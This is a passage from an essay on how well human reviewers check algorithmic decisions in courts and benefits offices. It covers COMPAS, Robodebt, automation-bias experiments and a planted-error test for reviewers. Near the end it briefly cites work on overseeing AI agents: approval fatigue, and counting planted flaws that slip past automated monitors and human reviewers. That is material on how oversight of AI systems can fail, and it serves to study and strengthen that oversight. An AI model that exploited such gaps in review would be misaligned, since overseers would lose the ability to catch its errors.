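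Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Loomis's judge later said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the score, so under this distinction he could justify the sentence without defending the formula. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

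A judge can't do that in a borderline case where the score makes the difference. The defendant would be entitled to ask why it did, and an honest answer would have to include the formula. With New Jersey's published point system, a judge could at least say that two of a defendant's four points came from a missed court date, and the defendant could explain that he was in hospital that day.

### What an English authority has to find out

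English law has an older rule that could require officials to ask about a tool before they use it. It comes from a House of Lords case about Tameside, near Manchester, where a newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools. This meant selecting pupils before the autumn term, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education minister thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to abolish selection.

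The minister lost. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that this duty of inquiry also applies when an official acts on an AI recommendation. If the recommendation materially influences the decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the facts of the case, whether the system suits the task, and how reliable it is. How much the authority must find out would depend on the law it is applying and how heavily it relies on the system.

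This would fill a gap in Britain's data protection law, whose safeguards for automated decisions stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved. An official might properly read the file of the woman whose rent claim the software rated 81 percent likely to be ineligible, but still be swayed by the score and refuse her. On Huq's argument, a court could still ask what the office knew about that score, such as whether anyone had checked how the software treats money that relatives repay. The official wouldn't have to run the tests personally, because legal responsibility lies with the public authority. But the office would need to know the results, and it would be sensible to tell the official.

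The duty is not very demanding, however. Courts leave it mainly to the authority to decide how far to inquire, and they intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. An office that had read one favourable test report from the seller might meet the duty. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, questions whether this standard is strict enough and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an authority depends on a system, the less rational it is for the authority to know nothing about it.

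The duty to inquire may grow with the stakes. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a 2025 High Court case suggesting that the Home Secretary must inquire more carefully than previously thought before detaining certain migrants who show evidence of severe mental illness. That case concerned people's health rather than software, so it supports Huq only by analogy.

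Even a successful challenge mainly makes the authority answerable. The court usually cancels the decision and has the authority decide again, and the authority may refuse the claim a second time for better reasons.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Detroit's investigators took the blame for a false facial recognition match, which made them a "moral crumple zone". Elish (2019) took the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of its operator (*Moral Crumple Zones*).

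One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane manually. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

News reports concentrated on the pilots, who made the fatal mistakes. But Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring a computer, so they had little practice at flying by hand when they suddenly had to do it. Elish observes that American regulations still make the pilot in command "directly responsible"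 for the aircraft, although software now controls most of the flight.

Human operators don't take the blame for every failure of an automated system. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and investigators blamed its software rather than the technicians, who had no way of seeing the fault. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish expects operators to become crumple zones mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. Wrongful benefit refusals usually come to light slowly, which should give investigators time to look beyond the official who signed them, though the signature on every refusal may still draw blame to that official.

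Elish writes about public blame and does not examine legal liability. The idea also fits some reviewers better than others. An official with forty seconds per file and a target to meet is in somewhat the same position as the pilots. A judge who has the whole file, hears both sides and can order something else has much more control, and would deserve more of the blame for approving a bad recommendation.

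### Robodebt and the missing compliance officer

Under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's government removed the person closest to each decision from much of the process. The benefits agency had long compared the earnings people declared with those their employers reported to the tax office. Before Robodebt, a large mismatch was only a reason to investigate, and staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) explains that a compliance officer carried out each investigation manually.

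Robodebt, which began in 2015, relied heavily on averaging a person's income for the year across its 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would show her earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she would appear to have hidden income and to owe money. A compliance officer who asked for her payslips would have seen the mistake at once.

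From 2016, an online version of the Robodebt scheme calculated debts and notified people automatically. The Royal Commission that later investigated found "no meaningful human intervention" in either step, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that by November 2019 the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

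According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. That is good evidence for human review, but only for review that looks beyond the calculation. BTW Media points out that the scheme had several versions, starting with a manual one in 2015. The commission found that income averaging, as the government used it, was neither accurate nor lawful, so an officer who averaged the income by hand and looked no further would have produced the same false debt. The old process protected people because officers gathered evidence, and a signature without that work would have added no protection.

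The commission also examined the responsibility of people well above the staff who handled cases. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that the social services department warned in early 2015 that the scheme might need a change in the law. On 20 February, the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned this possibility, and he agreed to develop the proposal. The commission found that the version later taken to cabinet was misleading.

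Ministers and senior officials were therefore formally responsible for Robodebt throughout, and some had seen the legal problem in writing, yet it ran for more than four years. Until the government dropped the debts, the people told to pay them bore most of the cost. The commission's recommendations on automation call for a clear way to seek review, plain explanations of how a system works, and publication of its rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. They do not rely on naming a person responsible for each decision.

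### Whether a named person takes more care

People probably check more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. The best experimental support comes from Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who followed up their flight-simulator study in 2000. Participants held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer of the errors that come from trusting an automated aid. This fits their earlier finding that students who felt the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors.

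Accountability can also make people try to avoid blame instead of trying to be accurate, as seems to have happened with the bail judges facing re-election and with Kentucky's judges. All of them were already publicly responsible for their decisions, but the mistakes they could expect others to blame them for had changed.

Putting a person's name on a decision may have no effect if no one is likely to ask them about it. The judge in Nimat Shahid's divorce signed an order containing invented cases, and having to sign did not slow Cigna's doctors down. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that even a strict legal duty may not make people feel that a system's actions are their own unless they also have enough training and experience with it. That seems likely, though they don't present experimental evidence for it.

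The simulator study is encouraging, but its participants could find the right answer on their screens, and someone was certain to look at their results. A benefits official often has neither advantage. An office could test whether accountability helps its own staff by telling a random half that a supervisor will ask them to explain some of their decisions. It could then compare how accurately the two halves decide old files with known answers.

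## What makes a human check effective

Officials may check more carefully if they know they will have to explain their decisions, but that won't help an official who has no bank statements to read or can't change the result. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to oversee a system effectively. The first three make the person morally responsible for the outcome. The fourth rules out someone who could prevent harm but doesn't want to, such as a racist reviewer of university admissions who overrides the software when it ranks people of colour highly. All four are matters of degree, so a check good enough for parking fines may be too weak for prison sentences.

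### What a judge and a benefits officer need

Causal power is the ability to change the result. A judge who sees a risk score nearly always has it. A benefits officer may have an override button but know that a supervisor reverses most overrides, so the button is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Lacking a real choice can also change how people see their role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one.

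Reviewers must also be able to override an output without being penalised. Officers who have to file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand because they aren't sure they can justify changing it. New Jersey's bail judges face a mild version of this problem. An office could avoid it by asking officers for a one-sentence explanation whether they accept or override the output.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise that something is wrong and decide what to do about it. A judge needs the case file, argument from both sides, and some idea of how often the score is wrong. The benefits officer needs the claimant's bank statements as well as the software's summary, and time to read them. The reviewer must also be competent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, recommends that reviewers be able to do the task unaided and practise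 it regularly. It also advises against sending a decision for human approval if the reviewer has less time than a competent person would need to review it.

A human checker needs self-control, which here means being able to pay attention and act on what one decides. A judge with eighty draft orders to review late in the afternoon may lack it, as may an officer who has spent all day approving sound refusals.

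Someone with fitting intentions wants to prevent the harm. A judge worried about re-election or an officer whose bonus depends on closing files has a competing aim. Paying people to be accurate may not overcome the software's influence. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points, and raising the stakes did not significantly change that drop.

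These four conditions apply only to the reviewer. The person affected also needs the notice, reasons and redress that Crick calls for, because she may be the only one who can explain an unusual payment. A defendant can usually correct the record through a lawyer at the hearing. For a claimant, the equivalent might be a letter that identifies the suspicious payment and gives her two weeks to explain it before her benefit stops.

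### Deciding before seeing the advice

Reviewers who form their own view before seeing the machine's can compare the two. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this approach with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation and sometimes a statement of its confidence. Others were given one of three designs that researchers call cognitive forcing functions: they had to choose before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "time-outs" interrupt quick judgments.

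| Share who chose the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. An office that chose its software based on staff preference could easily pick a less effective version.

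In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested a task closer to a court's. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements, with advice from a supposed AI that was wrong about the third defendant. They modelled the procedure on RisCanvi, a risk tool for prisoners in Catalonia. Officials reportedly disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2 percent of the time.

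The AI's advice about the last defendant was wrong. Of the participants who judged that defendant before seeing the advice, 66.2 percent were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who saw the advice first. But the benefit mostly disappeared once the first group saw the advice and had to confirm or change it. At that step, 43.2 percent of them gave the right answer, compared with 34.2 percent of the other group, and the difference was not significant. The AI was right about the other two defendants, and participants who judged before seeing the advice did worse on them. Only 35.1 percent of that group judged both correctly on their own, compared with 63.2 percent of those who had already seen the advice.

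An office that has staff decide before seeing the software's answer should record their decision. If the two differ, a colleague who has seen neither could decide the case, so that the first officer doesn't simply switch to the software's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a small study of 27 people, found that participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8 percent of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9 percent when they were most confident.

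An officer who decides every case before seeing the software's output has already done the work the software was supposed to save. A judge must study the case anyway, so writing down a provisional ruling before seeing the score adds little work. A benefits office could limit this requirement to proposed refusals.

### Pauses, explanations and confidence figures

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) asked people to solve 30 problems with an AI's help and to rate their trust in it after each one. Trust strongly affected how they used the advice. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. But when their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

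In a version of the experiment with science questions, participants whose trust was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds before giving a final answer. They followed wrong advice less often and became more accurate. Ten seconds is long enough to reconsider a two-option science question, but a benefits officer could wait that long without opening the file.

Explanations meant to help people check an AI can make its wrong advice more convincing. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on a tutoring task. When the AI was wrong and gave only its answer, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the public 75.5 percent. Written reasoning made people significantly more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. When the AI gave written reasoning alone, the tutors were no longer significantly better than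 the public. Judges who review AI drafts may have the same problem, since a draft ruling consists largely of written reasoning.

Explaining why the AI might be wrong works better. Srinivasan and Thomason showed such explanations to people when their trust was high, which reduced their acceptance of wrong advice by 10 to 23 percent. Showing them every time helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading them. But an office would have trouble knowing when to show them. The researchers could not reliably infer trust from behaviour, and their participants, unlike benefits officers, learned the right answer after every problem.

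In the meal experiment, telling people how confident the AI was did no better than an explanation alone. A better display may change how often people agree with a machine without helping them see when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found this in an experiment that varied the detail and form of the advice. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, so about two-thirds of their overrides were mistakes.

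Confidence figures may be more useful for deciding which cases people should review. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that decide a case on their own when only one answer is plausible, and otherwise give a person a short list to choose from. For certain tasks, people choosing from such a list were more accurate. The danger is that no one reviews the software's confident mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, however competent the reviewers are.

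A simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) suggests that SNAP, the US food benefit programme, should keep some ordinary review of payments alongside staff review of cases flagged by AI. Even when the AI caught every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, and adding ordinary review raised that to 27.

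### A second reviewer, or fewer files

Little evidence supports the popular remedy of adding a second reviewer. The students in Skitka's experiment did no better in pairs than alone, and none of the newer experiments described here tests two reviewers who work separately. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the checking to the other.

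The rule for combining two reviewers' opinions matters as much as the number of reviewers. In the earlier example, a reviewer who corrected 40 percent of the software's errors but overturned 3 percent of its correct outputs raised the total from 50 errors per 1,000 cases to 58.5. With a second such reviewer, if either can overturn the software, they correct 32 errors but introduce about 56, for a total of 74. If both must agree to overturn it, they correct only eight but introduce about one, for a total of 43. These figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely if they had the same training or discuss the case. Requiring agreement also makes it harder to help a claimant whose problem only one reviewer notices.

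Limiting caseloads is even more intuitively appealing, but the closest evidence comes from a workshop that did not compare workloads. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), 12 experienced graders had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began regrading every answer, then concluded they could not finish. They then considered checking only some answers, such as those with full marks or none, or those where a stricter mark made a student fail. Some suggested checking the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

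When an office sets an impossible caseload, its staff choose for themselves which cases to check, and not always for good reasons. It would do better to work out how long a competent officer takes to read a file and set the caseload from that. If it can't afford enough officers, it should choose openly which files they will check.

The share of work that people need to review also depends on the software. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would miss a large difference in the staff needed for review.

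### Boredom, targets and questioned overrides

The graders in the workshop complained of boredom, tiredness and feeling useless. Those who found a purpose, such as saving a student from failing because of an AI mistake, had a better experience. One felt bad about lowering marks that the AI had set too high, because the student would have kept them if no one had checked. A benefits officer might similarly find it easier to reverse a refusal than to stop a payment, which would make review better at correcting wrongful refusals than wrongful payments.

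Faas and colleagues interpreted these reactions with SMART, a model from work psychology that recommends stimulating work, mastery, agency, relationships and tolerable demands. They suggest mixing different types of case, letting reviewers choose the order, and showing them what their corrections change. They also suggest a button for changing a mark but none for accepting one, so that reviewers don't feel they must regrade everything. This design suits a quality check on a sample but is a poor fit for refusals, because under its test the ICO expects a person to consider every decision.

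Approving a machine's work for long periods may also make people worse at judging it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They write about AI agents, which carry out many steps and repeatedly ask a person for permission. People develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve, and over time they lose the skills they would need to step in. A benefits officer who checks a single score has far less to follow, but gives repeated approvals in much the same way.

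Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, adding deliberate friction at important points, and protecting their skills. These proposals are sensible, but the paper does not test them. Rotation could simply mean that each officer decides claims without the software one day a week, which would also provide the regular practice that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends.

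Managers can make a human check ineffective. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets reward quick acceptance of a machine's output. An officer who must close 60 files a day has little reason to override the machine if doing so takes half an hour and prompts a call from the supervisor. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) raises a similar worry about Avola, a decision-support tool listed in a public register of algorithms. According to the register, caseworkers have the final say, but managers may pass on the idea that the tool simply applies the law, and few caseworkers would feel free to dispute that.

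Questioning workers every time they agree with the system would be a mistake. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers relied less on AI recommendations when a human resources evaluator could see how much they relied on them. The drop was equivalent to rejecting 14 percent of the recommendations they would otherwise have accepted. People who reject good advice to look independent make more mistakes. A manager who wants to encourage accuracy should review a random sample of agreements and overrides, and ask the same questions about both.

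### A test for one office

Most of these results come from volunteers doing short, artificial tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds across research on oversight. An office therefore needs to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, but that figure does not show how effective the checks are.

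Planting known errors is the most direct way to find out. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind for AI developers, which counts the planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. For a benefits office that scores 2,000 files a month, the test could work like this:

1. **Prepare 100 files with wrong outputs.** Staff outside the review team adapt closed cases and change the names. Half contain an error that a document contradicts, such as a loan counted as income. In the other half, the software's summary omits something important. Both halves include wrongful refusals and wrongful payments.
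2. **Mix them into the month's work.** The files enter before any step that decides which cases people see. Officers know that the office runs tests but not which files are planted, and the system blocks letters and payments for those files.
3. **Find the right answers for real files.** Senior officers decide a random 200 of the 2,000 without seeing the score or the first officer's answer. This gives an estimate of how often the software is wrong. They do the same for every file on which an officer overrode the software.
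4. **Record three figures.** The detection rate is the share of the 100 planted errors that officers correct. The false override rate is the share of the software's correct outputs on real files that officers wrongly change. The third is the time each officer spends on each file, including the median and the shortest times.

Suppose the senior officers find that the software is wrong in 4 percent of real files, or 80 a month. The table shows four possible results, assuming that officers catch real errors as often as planted ones.

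| Planted errors caught | False override rate | Median time per file | Real errors after review | What the office should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1% | 11 minutes | 35 | Keep the review |
| 60 | 2% | 8 minutes | 70 | Improve it and test again |
| 40 | 3% | 9 minutes | 106 | Stop relying on it |
| 5 | 0.1% | 40 seconds | 78 | Stop relying on it |

The office should set its limits before it sees the results. A reasonable rule is to stop relying on review if officers catch fewer than 60 of the 100 planted errors, or if their false overrides do at least as much harm as their corrections prevent. If they catch 60, the true detection rate is probably between about 50 and 69 percent, so the office can be fairly confident that officers who meet the first limit catch at least half of errors. Whether half is enough is a value judgment, and an office that can stop someone's rent should probably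 demand more.

The officers in the third row spend nine minutes on each file and clearly influence decisions, so they might meet the legal requirement for meaningful involvement while making the results worse. Those in the last row change almost no decisions, so the office should treat its refusals as automated.

If the office stops relying on review, it should keep the officers and, until a new test succeeds, have them decide proposed refusals without seeing the score. If changes to caseload, training or procedure don't help, the office should withdraw the software or show that it is good enough to work alone.

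The test's sample of 200 files gives only a rough error rate. If it finds errors in 4 percent of files, the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 8 percent, so the office would need several months of results to settle a close case like the one in the second row. In a team of five, each officer would see about 20 planted errors, too few to rank the officers fairly. The planted errors also cover only mistakes that someone thought of.

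Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may make officers more alert than usual. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found some evidence for this when it tested an AI model as the reviewer of financial drafts. The model checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more frequent. The simplest solution is to keep planting a few errors every month, so that the test becomes part of normal work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* already recommends this to keep reviewers in practice.

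### What review costs and who pays

*Counting the Bandages* also shows how much detection can depend on effort. Its AI reviewer caught none of the planted errors when it couldn't look up any lines of the original accounts, 32 percent with one look-up, 48 percent with three, and all of them with nine. People may behave differently, but an officer can't find a contradiction in a document they never open, and opening documents takes paid time.

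The ICO has not estimated the cost of that time, which is the largest expense for an office that takes review seriously. Its draft assessment estimates that reading and understanding its new guidance will cost each organisation £111. It also lists continuing costs, such as testing for fairness and keeping records, but gives no amounts and attributes most of them to the law rather than the guidance. That is a reasonable way to assess guidance.

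Reviewing 2,000 files a month at ten minutes each takes about 333 hours. If an officer's time costs £25 an hour, that is about £8,300 a month, or £100,000 a year. Approving the same files in forty seconds each would cost about £560 a month. If senior officers need 20 minutes for each file they decide, the test would take roughly 115 hours in a month, so most offices would probably run the full version only once or twice a year.

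Whether a check is worth the staff time depends on whose losses the office counts. In *Counting the Bandages*, a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours, so checking everything saved time only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts were wrong. Suppose a wrongful refusal takes up two hours of the benefits office's staff time when the claimant challenges it. A ten-minute check then saves staff time only if more than 8.3 percent of proposed refusals are wrong, even if the officer catches every error and adds none. If the office also counts 20 hours that the claimant spends on phone calls, forms and borrowing money for rent, the threshold falls below 1 percent. If the software is wrong 4 percent of the time, skipping the check would save staff time, but claimants would lose far more time than the office saved.

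The ICO notes that automated mistakes often harm people through delay, stress or unfair outcomes, and that people can't easily switch to another provider of public services. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) classifies welfare systems by whether the state or the recipient bears the burden of false positives, for example through suspended benefits. An agency could take on some of that burden by continuing payments until a person has properly reviewed a proposed refusal, and by compensating claimants for wrongful refusals. It could also require the software's supplier to pay for the extra review if the error rate is higher than promised.
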